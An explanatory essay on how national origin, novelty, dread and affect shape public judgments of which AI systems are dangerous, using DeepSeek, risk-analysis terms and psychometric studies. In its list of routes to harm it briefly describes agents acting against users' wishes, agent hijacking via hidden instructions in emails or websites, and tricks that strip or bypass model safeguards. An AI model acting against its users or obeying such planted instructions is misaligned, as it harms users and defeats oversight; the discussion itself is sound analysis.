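# How national identity and affect shape public judgments of which AI systems are dangerous

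## What is judged when an AI system is called dangerous

Non-specialists judge how dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) system is partly by what it can do, but also by its country of origin, its novelty and the feelings it evokes. How people make these judgments became a practical question in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable AI model that anyone could download. Since then, American officials have ordered DeepSeek's products removed from the computers of civilian federal agencies, and China's minister of state security has named two American models as a danger to Chinese infrastructure.

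Ordinary users make the same kind of judgment on a smaller scale. In early 2025 Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular users of AI in Shanghai for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, and 17 strongly preferred Chinese tools. One graduate student in her twenties used DeepSeek instead of ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, because her data might end up with the US government. But she switched to ChatGPT when she wanted to complain about her university, so that the Chinese government would not find out. The American order against DeepSeek rests partly on the same worry that a foreign government could get the data. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security objected that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese authorities could get at sensitive American data.

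The student's belief is about who might read her messages and what that reader might do to her. She does not think ChatGPT is bad at its job, since she calls it powerful. The chatbots stay the same between her two choices, but the government she is worried about changes. Other people in the same interviews had different reasons. A lawyer distrusted Chinese chatbots because they gave him stock answers about the government's failings. A schoolteacher chose the Chinese chatbot Doubao because it felt like backing her own team. That is hardly a belief about danger, though her answer on a survey form might look just like the student's.

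Experiments show a similar split between two kinds of trust. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults talk to the same chatbot, telling some that it was American and others that it was Chinese. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust, the belief that a system is sincere, principled and well-meaning, but did not change functionality trust, the belief that a system is competent and works. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), a study of DeepSeek and ChatGPT users in China, makes roughly the same distinction between an emotional bond with a system and confidence in its abilities.

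### Hazard, risk, perceived risk and threat

Some of the confusion comes from the word "dangerous" itself. Risk analysts have several more exact words, but they have never agreed on one set of definitions. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) calls a single agreed set unrealistic and lists seven definitions of risk. The differences between the words are still clear enough to use.

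A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. A risk is the chance of a harm combined with its severity. OPSS, the British government's product safety office, points out that a risk can therefore be large because the hazard is great or because the harm is likely. Perceived risk is how risky people judge something to be, and researchers usually measure it by asking for ratings or rankings. The US Department of Homeland Security notes in its *DHS Risk Lexicon* (2010) that emotion or personal experience may drive perceived risk.

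A threat is danger that people attribute to an actor, based on the actor's ability and intent to do harm. Official usage is looser. The DHS entry for "threat" also covers natural events, and the glossary by Aven and colleagues allows for the threat of an earthquake. For people or states, though, DHS requires both ability and intent, so an adversary that has the intent but lacks the capability is not yet a threat.

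People can rank the danger of two systems differently depending on which of these they have in mind. For example, a hospital might use two AI systems. One is an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as reading files, sending messages and running programs, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. The agent manages the patient database. The other system is a chatbot that clerks use to draft letters. All figures in this example are invented.

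| | Agent | Chatbot | Ranked as more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard: the most records it could expose | 10,000 | 1,000 | Agent |
| Threat: chance that someone attacks through it in a year | 50% | 4% | Agent |
| Chance that such an attack succeeds | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2 | Chatbot |
| Risk: records lost in an average year | 1 | 20 | Chatbot |

The risk row follows a method that DHS describes for deliberate attacks. Analysts multiply the chance that someone tries, the chance that the attempt works, and the size of the loss. For the agent, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.0002 × 10,000, or one record a year, since criminals want the database badly but the hospital guards it well. For the chatbot, it is 0.04 × 0.5 × 1,000, or twenty records a year.

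The table omits perceived risk because only the staff can supply it. If the agent comes from a foreign company and the chatbot from a familiar domestic one, the staff may well call the agent more dangerous. They would be right about the hazard and the threat but wrong about the risk. If the two companies were swapped, the staff may call the chatbot more dangerous, even though every figure in the table would stay the same.

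### Five things the answer may be about

Even when the terms are defined, it is often unclear what a person is judging. "DeepSeek" is the name of a company, its app and a family of models. Someone who calls DeepSeek dangerous may mean the model, the company, the state that has power over the company, the state that regulates the system in its users' country, or the users themselves.

It is easiest to judge a model separately from the company that made it when the model is open-weight. This means that anyone can download its weights, the numbers acquired in training that determine how it responds, and run it on their own machines. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested DeepSeek's models, it ran downloaded weights instead of using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's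 *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Its results therefore apply to the model and not to what the company does with messages people type into its app. Servers in China are a reason to worry about the app, but the American order also covers other firms' products built with DeepSeek, some of which may never contact a Chinese server. The case against those products has to rest on some other danger.

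The company's home state can tell it what to do. In July 2026 The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) described meetings at which Chinese authorities discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, so a foreign customer could lose a supplier through a decision in which neither had a say. In the US Congress, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) focuses on this power in a joint report on Chinese models. Its foreword compares them to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. It also objects that the technology was developed under the authority of the Chinese Communist Party, an objection that a good test score for the model would not answer.

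The state whose laws protect a system's users may not be the state that has power over the company. An office worker in Shanghai told the interviewers that if something went wrong with a Chinese system, she could defend her rights as a citizen, but if her data leaked to the United States, she would not know which number to call. She was worried about having no remedy, and that would be a problem even if the American company behaved perfectly. When an American uses ChatGPT, the same government has power over the company and writes the rules, but when an American uses DeepSeek's app, Beijing has power over the company and Washington writes the rules.

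People who call an AI system dangerous may also be judging its users. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use an open-weight model however they like, including for cyberattacks. Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help writing malware. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the safeguards on released weights are relatively easy to remove and that nobody can undo the release. A criminal who removes the safeguards from a Chinese model may live anywhere, so a person who fears that criminal has no special reason to fear China.

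Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, raised a concern closer to this last kind when he named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), he said the models endanger China's critical infrastructure by making it much more efficient to find security flaws and write malware, though he gave no example of an attack. His complaint was about what someone could do with the models, not where their users' data goes.

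### Routes to harm

Most of the worries that officials and testers have voiced about particular AI systems fall under six routes to harm.

- Data reaching a government: a state reads what people type or upload, because it can search the company's servers or make the company hand the data over.
- Slanted or censored answers: the model repeats a government's version of events or avoids a subject, sometimes in one language only, as CAISI found with the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, which censors heavily in Chinese and rather little in English.
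- Weak safeguards against misuse: the model helps with phishing or malware once someone applies a well-known trick for getting past its refusals, a weakness that NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* documents.
- Agent hijacking: an attacker hides instructions in an email, a website or some code that an agent reads and so turns it from its user's task, which attackers managed at least once against each of the 13 leading models in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.
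- A capable agent acting against its users' wishes: the agent does things that its users did not want and may be unable to stop, a danger that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls loss of control and places among malfunctions, apart from malicious use.
- Military use by a rival: a hostile state's armed forces use the system or get help from the company behind it, the subject of an annex by the House Homeland Security Committee on the Chinese developer Zhipu and the cyberspace force of China's army.

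A system's origin can be evidence about some of the six harms, but how good the evidence is depends on the harm. If someone downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them as a plain chatbot on a computer with no internet connection, the developer cannot collect their data. The answers are still slanted, because the slant is in the weights. Hijacking is very unlikely, because the chatbot reads nothing that a stranger could have tampered with. Whether this person uses the model also has no effect on any work the developer does for an army.

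### Rating one system and comparing two

A survey can ask how dangerous one system is or which of two systems is more dangerous, and these questions measure different things. Suppose one respondent rates the danger of ChatGPT at 8 out of 10 and DeepSeek at 9, while another rates them at 2 and 3. Both rate DeepSeek as more dangerous by one point, but the first respondent is frightened of AI and the second is not. A ranking alone would not show this difference. If the survey asked only about DeepSeek, the first respondent's 9 would look like fear of a Chinese system, when nearly all of it is fear of AI.

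DHS makes a related distinction between absolute risk, which has meaning by itself in units such as lives lost per year, and relative risk, which has meaning only in comparison with other values that analysts built in the same way. Its lexicon gives an example of a misleading comparison. Car accidents fell from 800 last year to 100 this year, but trips fell from 100,000 to 10,000, so the accident rate rose from 0.8% to 1%. Comparing two chatbots by counting the bad news stories about each can mislead in the same way, because the one with more users will tend to produce more stories.

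A comparison can also be distorted, meaning that some feature moves the ranking by more than its information justifies. This definition is fairly strict so that people cannot call a ranking distorted just because they dislike it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 6 in every 100 chatbots from one country pass their users' data to their government, and 3 in every 100 from another country do. Someone who knows only where two chatbots come from should rank the first country's chatbot as more likely to leak, though the evidence is weak. Now suppose a test shows that the second country's chatbot has faulty software, which adds a 10 in 100 chance of a leak, while the first's software is sound. The fault adds more risk than the 3 in 100 difference between the countries, so a person who still ranks the first country's chatbot as likelier to leak has given the country label too much weight.

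However, a person can arrive at the same ranking innocently, by minding a leak to a foreign government far more than a leak to a thief. That is a view about severity, which is part of risk. The Shanghai student's two opposite rankings make sense on these terms, since being overheard by the Chinese government would do her more harm when she is complaining about her university. The definition does cover a label that spreads from one harm to another, as when a person learns that a company must answer to a foreign state and concludes that its agents are more likely to disobey their users.

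It is harder to say how useful a country label is once someone has tested the system. If testers have measured how often attackers can hijack a particular model, knowing its country of origin should add little to an estimate of that rate. The House Homeland Security Committee would reply that Chinese models can differ in their behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If so, the label is still somewhat useful after testing, but we would need evidence about what the tests miss to say how much.

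## Dread and novelty: how people rank technologies by danger

A country label is one of many things that can affect how dangerous a technology seems. Since the 1970s psychologists have asked people to rank the danger of technologies from bicycles to nuclear reactors, and the rankings follow death counts only loosely. Much of the remaining variation is associated with two groups of traits, called the dread factor and the unknown factor. Hazards high on the dread factor seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary, while those high on the unknown factor seem new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and little understood. A chatbot that a foreign company released last week can score high on the unknown factor before anyone has measured what harm it does, so it matters how psychologists derived the two factors and how much they explain.

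### From thousands of ratings to two factors

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues introduced the psychometric method in 1978, with members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands as raters. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study as closely as they could with American adults recruited online in 2013, and kept the answers of 75 of them.

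The raters saw the same 30 activities and technologies as in 1978, from vaccinations and skiing to handguns and nuclear power. The researchers asked 33 of them to judge how risky each item was, considering the risk of dying. These raters sorted the items, gave the least risky one a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky. The other 42 judged benefits in the same way. Then all 75 rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine traits, such as how new the risk is and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once.

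The researchers then averaged the ratings for each hazard on each trait, reducing 20,250 ratings to 270 averages, nine for each of the 30 hazards. On the scale from killing people one at a time to killing many at once, nuclear power averaged 5.97 and swimming 2.38.

The nine traits overlap. Raters tended to see the same hazards as involuntary and hard to control, and the average ratings on those two traits had a correlation of 0.80. Factor analysis uses such overlaps to replace the nine columns of average ratings with a few new ones, each a weighted sum of the original nine. The first new column captures as much of the variation among hazards as a single weighted sum can. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible and is uncorrelated with the first. In 2013, two columns captured 84% of the variation, and a third would have added only 6%. In 1978, two columns captured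 80%.

The table gives the loadings, which are the correlations between each trait and each factor. A loading near 1 means the trait and factor rise together, and one near 0 means they are unrelated.

| Trait | Unknown factor, 1978 | Unknown factor, 2013 | Dread factor, 1978 | Dread factor, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.87 | 0.88 | −0.14 | 0.31 |
| Unknown to the people exposed | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.39 | 0.03 |
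| Unknown to science | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | 0.83 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Newness and both kinds of ignorance were associated with the unknown factor in both 1978 and 2013. Uncontrollability also belonged with that factor in 1978, and even gut-level dread leaned slightly that way, but by 2013 both clearly belonged with the dread factor. The 2013 pattern is closer to what Slovic and his colleagues found in their later work. Both samples were too small for a proper statistical comparison, so it is hard to say whether Americans' views changed or the two groups of raters differed. The two factors summarise how a particular group rated a particular list of hazards,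 and a different list could shift them.

### Nuclear power and two meanings of "risk"

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared ratings of the 30 items by League members, students, Active Club members and experts in risk assessment. The three lay groups agreed on a good deal, rating handguns and motor vehicles highly risky and vaccinations and home appliances fairly safe. But League members and students ranked nuclear power first, while the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts judged nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did, and X-rays, surgery, swimming and ordinary electric power more risky.

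To find out what the raters meant by risk, the researchers collected technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' risk scores correlated with those estimates at 0.92, and the lay groups' scores at between 0.50 and 0.62. The researchers concluded that the experts equated an activity's risk with its annual deaths. This was a fairly literal reading of the task, since the instructions were about dying.

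Lay raters considered more than annual deaths. The researchers could predict the judgments of the League members and students almost perfectly from how many deaths these raters expected in a normal year and in a disastrous year, how much dread the hazard caused, and how likely a mishap was to kill. The experts' judgments were unrelated to any of the nine traits.

Most of the dispute over nuclear power was about how bad a disastrous year could be. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in such a year, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The official Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of happening in the next year. An analyst who averages over years would multiply the two and get less than a hundredth of a death a year from that accident, far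 fewer than cars cause. Someone concerned with the worst case would look at the 3,300 deaths instead, or at a larger number that includes later cancers. The two sides therefore disagreed about both the size of the worst accident and whether "risk" means the average or the worst case.

Radiation alone does not explain why people fear nuclear power, since they fear X-rays much less. In 2013, raters thought science understood the risks of the two about equally well, but they rated nuclear power 5.28 for dread and X-rays 2.49, and they gave nuclear power about three times the perceived risk. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) describes the same split in surveys from the United States and elsewhere. The public fears nuclear power and nuclear waste more than most radiation experts do, and X-rays and natural radon gas less.

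Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist and persistent critic of the method, objects that the experts of 1979 were a very small group of risk assessors who claimed expertise on everything from skiing to pesticides. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) reports that specialists rate a risk much lower than the public does mainly when they are responsible for it. Nuclear engineers rated nuclear power much lower than the public did but rated radon about the same, which fits badly with Slovic's account of radon. If Sjöberg is right, an expert's low rating may partly reflect the expert's job.

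### New, unobservable and little understood

"Novelty" can mean several things that do not always occur together. A risk is new if people have not lived with it for long. It is unobservable if the harm happens out of sight of the person who suffers it, as when a company copies a user's messages from its own server. It is little understood if nobody can say how the harm arises or how often. An old risk can be little understood, and a new one can be observable. For example, if a newly released chatbot cites a court case that does not exist, a lawyer can find the error by looking the case up.

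Raters do distinguish how unknown a hazard is from how risky it is. In the 2013 data, they thought the risks of food colouring were the least understood, both by the people exposed and by science, yet its perceived risk of 17 tied for last place. They still rated nuclear power the newest of all 30 hazards, more than fifty years after the first power stations opened. On the overall unknown factor, however, it had dropped from an extreme position in 1978 to tenth place. It still ranked second in perceived risk, behind handguns, when it should have fallen a long way if people feared hazards because they were unknown.

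Fox-Glassman and Weber also estimated the effect of each trait while holding the other eight constant. One step towards "new" on the seven-point scale added about 14 points to perceived risk, while one step towards "known precisely to those exposed" added about 17. Average perceived risk ranged from 17 to 77 across the hazards. With only 30 hazards and nine overlapping traits, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The higher perceived risk of well-known hazards is less surprising given that people know the dangers of handguns, smoking and fire fighting very well.

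Familiarity may lower the demand for protection. In 1978, half of all judgments were that a hazard should be safer, compared with only 26% in 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber think growing familiarity is part of the reason, but many of the hazards had also become safer, and the League members surveyed in 1978 may have been stricter judges. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, concludes from several decades of work that novelty has little effect on perceived risk.

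The evidence on AI is mixed too. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reviews one study in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more and another in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier. Both findings can be true, because someone who uses a chatbot every day learns what it does well and how confident its wrong answers sound. Someone who has never heard of a system knows neither, so a pollster who asks them to rate it may record little more than a reaction to its name.

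### What the averages hide

Sjöberg's main criticism is of studies that average ratings across people. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, Sjöberg (1996) found that the psychometric traits explain only about 20% of the variance in people's risk ratings when individuals are analyzed separately. Studies that used averages had reported 60% or more, a claim he calls a statistical illusion.

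Suppose, for example, that the average risk scores of a set of hazards have a variance of 1, and individuals' scores for any one hazard scatter around its average with a variance of 3. A trait that tracks the hazards' averages perfectly then explains 1/4, or 25%, of the variance in individual scores. If a researcher averages the scores of 75 raters, the variance from scatter shrinks to 3/75, or 0.04, and the same trait explains 1/1.04, or about 96%, of the variance in the averaged scores, even though the individual scores are unchanged.

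However, part of the drop in explained variation comes from asking why one person fears nuclear power more than another does, instead of why people in general fear it more than X-rays. In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) noticed that most critics had both stopped averaging people's ratings and started comparing people instead of technologies. Using data from Santiago, Chile, they separated the two changes and found that each lowered the explained variation by a similar amount.

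Other studies have given the method more support. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, found that 131 residents of Norwich in England rated the same hazards differently, but that the link between the traits and perceived risk largely held for individuals too. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) supports the view that the classic factors explain differences between people better than researchers had thought. For AI, the two factors can therefore reasonably explain why the public ranks one system above another, but they are much weaker at predicting which members of the public will be afraid of DeepSeek.

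Sjöberg also objects that people probably dread something because they already think it is dangerous, rather than the reverse. Better statistics would not settle this, because ratings given in one sitting cannot show which came first. His own alternative has the same weakness. In a Swedish survey about nuclear waste, he explained well over 60% of the variance in perceived risk, but one of his predictors was people's attitude to nuclear power, which they may dislike because the waste seems risky.

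Even if dread does drive the rankings, that may not be a mistake. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic defended lay raters, arguing that they have a richer idea of risk than experts do because they consider things a death count omits, such as whether people accepted the risk and can control it. But he has never held that lay judgment is always sound. In *Perceived risk* (1981), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein start from biases in both lay people and experts, and warn that faulty judgments can misdirect efforts to manage risk.

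Slovic's defence seems to hold for judgments based on values, but not for factual mistakes. Someone who thinks a thousand deaths in one accident are worse than a thousand separate deaths is making a moral judgment, which fatality statistics cannot refute. But someone who expects a reactor accident to kill 100,000 people is making a prediction, which can be badly wrong. Researchers cannot tell from a dread rating which kind of judgment produced it.

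### AI on the same scales

Brauner and colleagues applied a version of the method to AI in a study first circulated in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's release made the national origin of AI systems a public issue. They wrote 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat", and had each participant rate a random 15. The participants were 1,100 adults who roughly matched the German population and 119 academics who work on AI.

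| Average rating, from −100 to +100 | AI academics | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risky | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Beneficial | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Positive overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The public saw more risk and less benefit than academics did. The gap in perceived risk was about 15 points, but the standard deviation within each group was around 60, so many academics were more worried than many lay people. Perceived risk counted about half as much as perceived benefit in the public's overall judgment, and about a third as much in the academics'.

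The academics' ratings are not a neutral benchmark. The academics volunteered after the team contacted about 450 researchers. Of these volunteers, 77 were in Germany and 11 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. Sjöberg's point about responsibility also applies, since they study and build the technology they were rating.

Brauner and colleagues did not ask about dread, so their study does not show where its scenarios fall on the two factors. One result is suggestive of dread, though. The public thought it more likely than the academics did that AI will destroy humanity and that humans will lose control of it, both extreme examples of catastrophic, uncontrollable hazards. The academics thought it more likely that AI will improve health, favour certain groups of people and become humorous. Members of the public who saw more risk also tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), which is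 the pattern that judging both from a single feeling, known as the affect heuristic, would produce.

A more recent survey, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), measured perceived unpredictability, which is close to the unknown factor. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented rules for AI. Respondents chose rules that put safety before innovation more often, by 12 percentage points. This preference was stronger among people who thought AI's effects on society were unpredictable and among people who thought AI was risky. But it was about equally strong whether the rules covered AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare. If dread of a particular use drove demands for safety, the preference should have been strongest for warfare, so these answers may express a view of AI in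 general.

Ratings of AI also depend on whose risk people have in mind. In a 1999 Swedish survey, Sjöberg found that people thought computers and the internet were much riskier for others than for themselves, a gap that is common for smoking but unusual for technologies. He attributes this gap to a feeling of control. The Shanghai student who chooses a chatbot according to whom she is complaining about has this kind of control, and might well call both chatbots dangerous for other people but safe enough for herself.

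### Three systems, one ranking

Suppose raters score a familiar domestic chatbot, a newly released foreign chatbot and an autonomous weapon, which picks and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. All the numbers here are invented. For simplicity, the dread and unknown factors are each the plain average of four traits. The danger score is five times the dread average plus the unknown average. Dread gets more weight because the evidence for novelty is weaker.

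| | Domestic chatbot | Foreign chatbot | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Catastrophic | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fatal | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Involuntary | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Dread average | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| New | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Unobservable | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Delayed | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Little understood | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Unknown average | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Danger score | 13.0 | 17.5 | 36.0 |

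Now suppose testers find the same rate of harmful answers in both chatbots, two per million conversations. The foreign chatbot still scores 4.5 points higher, entirely because it seems harder to control (2.5 points) and seems new, hidden and poorly understood (2 points).

Some of the gap may still be reasonable. If the domestic chatbot's rate rests on 200 harmful answers in 100 million conversations, its true rate is almost certainly close to two per million. If the foreign chatbot's rate rests on two harmful answers in one million, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per million. A cautious person can rank the newer system as more dangerous because of that uncertainty alone, but this reason disappears once the foreign chatbot has also had 100 million conversations at the same rate. The 2.5 points for control are different, because counting harmful answers won't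 reassure a user who doubts that a foreign company would ever answer a complaint.

The weapon shows the risk of relying too much on measured harm. If it is still in trials and has injured nobody, a ranking by recorded harm would put it last, below two chatbots, but the raters put it first because they know what it is for.

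## Affect: judging danger by how a thing feels

The inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit in the German survey also appears in psychologists' studies of pesticides, food additives and nuclear power. If a single feeling shapes both ratings, anything that makes people feel bad about an AI system, such as dislike of the country it comes from, could make it seem both more dangerous and less useful.

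*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as the felt goodness or badness of a thing. This feeling comes quickly and automatically, and people may not notice it. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging risks and benefits from that feeling instead of from separate estimates. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) describes an "affective pool" that holds all the good and bad associations a person has with something. Consulting the pool is much easier than listing pros and cons, particularly for someone who is busy or faces a complicated question.

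Affect in this sense is easy to confuse with mood, emotion and values. A mood is not about the thing people are judging. For example, a man who slept badly may rate a chatbot as riskier than he would have the day before. An emotion is more specific than a sense that something is good or bad. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they come with different beliefs about what is happening. A considered value judgment rests on a reason that the person can state and would stand by after thinking it over. The Shanghai student who uses a foreign chatbot to complain about her university has such a reason, and would presumably hold to it even if she found the chatbot's design ugly.

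### One feeling behind two answers

The argument for the affect heuristic starts from how risk and benefit ought to be related. Suppose there are four technologies, one for each combination of high or low risk and high or low benefit, so that risk and benefit are uncorrelated. People have little reason to tolerate the technology with high risk and low benefit, so suppose they ban it. The only high-risk technology left also has high benefit, and the correlation between risk and benefit rises from 0 to 0.5.

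People tend to rate riskier activities as less beneficial. They tend to rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, measured this relationship in two ways and found it robust. They also found that it depended on people's overall evaluation of an activity. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it did the reverse.

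The claim that risk and benefit are positively correlated in the real world is less certain than the finding that people's ratings of them are inversely correlated. Finucane and colleagues offer the positive correlation as a hypothesis, and cigarettes have survived for centuries with high risks and few benefits. The inverse ratings might also come from careful thought rather than feeling, since someone asked how risky a car is might answer with its "net riskiness", its risk minus its benefit.

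Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to separate these explanations. In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits to Australian society of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and air travel. A random half could take as long as they liked, while the others had 5.2 seconds per item. Working out a net risk takes effort, so if people were doing that, time pressure should have weakened the inverse relationship between perceived risks and benefits.

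The negative correlation between perceived risk and benefit was stronger under time pressure. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across people. The average was −0.37 for hurried students and −0.12 for the rest, and the correlation was more negative in the hurried group for 19 of the 23 items. For alcohol it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain this, because random errors should pull a correlation towards zero. But the sample was small, and when the researchers correlated each student's own ratings across items, the gap between the groups was modest (−0.45 against −0.33) and only borderline significant.

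The second experiment tested cause and effect more directly. The researchers asked 213 students in Oregon to rate the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated the technology again. Depending on the student's group, the texts said only that the risk was high, that the risk was low, that the benefit was high or that the benefit was low.

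The low-risk text on nuclear power described a good safety record and federal regulators at every plant. After reading it, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average benefit rating rose almost as much, from 5.25 to 6.02, though they had read nothing about benefits. If they had been inferring usefulness from safety, one would expect the benefit rating to have changed a good deal less.

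Individual students were less consistent. A text moved the rating it targeted in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and otherwise did not change. The effect is therefore a tendency in groups, and a particular person who thinks DeepSeek is useless does not necessarily think so because it frightens them.

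### What survived replication

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts and a plan registered in advance. Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, the changes in the two ratings correlated at −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with −0.75 in the original experiment. The table gives the average change, on the ten-point scale, in the rating that the text did not discuss.

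| What people read | Rating the text left out | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

The last row contradicts the theory. If people judged both risk and benefit by a single feeling, reading that a technology has little use should have made it seem more dangerous. The text convinced people that the benefits were low, but their risk ratings barely changed. Efendic and colleagues suggest that risks may arouse stronger feelings than missing benefits do, or that people know useless things are often harmless. For AI, this would mean that a report of a data leak could make a chatbot seem less useful, while a poor score on a mathematics test would not make it seem more dangerous.

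The replication also does not establish the mechanism, since neither team measured the feelings that the texts were supposed to change. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. They did ask the American participants about their current mood, and found the inverse relationship slightly stronger among people who felt more pleasant. Other researchers have found it stronger among people in a negative mood. These results may not conflict, since few of the American participants were in a bad mood, but the influence of mood is uncertain.

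### Why a small chance can feel like a large one

The affect heuristic concerns ratings, but feelings can also affect what people do. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* distinguishes risk as feelings, the fast and intuitive reaction to danger, from risk as analysis, which uses logic and scientific deliberation. The first phrase comes from Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), whose *Risk as Feelings* argues that fear or unease can guide behaviour directly, rather than through an estimate of probability. When the feeling and the estimate conflict, people often act on the feeling, so someone who believes that flying is safer than driving may still drive out of fear.

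Feelings respond mainly to a mental picture of what might happen, so they change little with its probability. A person imagines much the same electric shock whether its chance is 1% or 99%. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a shock at each probability. The median answer rose only from $7 at 1% to $10 at 99%. For a $20 loss, which evokes a less vivid picture, it rose from $1 to $18.

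Fears about AI often involve outcomes that are easy to picture and chances that are hard to estimate. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause a deadly epidemic and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The expected harm from the first is a hundred times greater, but both bring the same epidemic to mind. A person who judges by that image could easily rank the second model as more dangerous if its maker has an unfamiliar name.

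### Fear and anger pull apart

If all that mattered was whether a feeling was good or bad, fear and anger should both make the world seem more dangerous. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) tested this in a national experiment. About two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the researchers used writing tasks and news reports about the attacks to make some of a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans more afraid and others angrier. They then asked how likely various harms were, from terrorism and from more ordinary causes.

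Fear raised people's estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, while anger lowered both. The researchers found the same pattern with emotions they had not induced, so the effect did not depend on the writing task or the news reports. Women gave higher risk estimates than men, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap.

Lerner and her colleagues explain the difference by the beliefs that accompany each emotion. Fear comes with uncertainty and a sense that one cannot control events, while anger comes with certainty about who is to blame and confidence that something can be done about it. An angry person may therefore be sure that an enemy means harm and still expect the enemy to fail.

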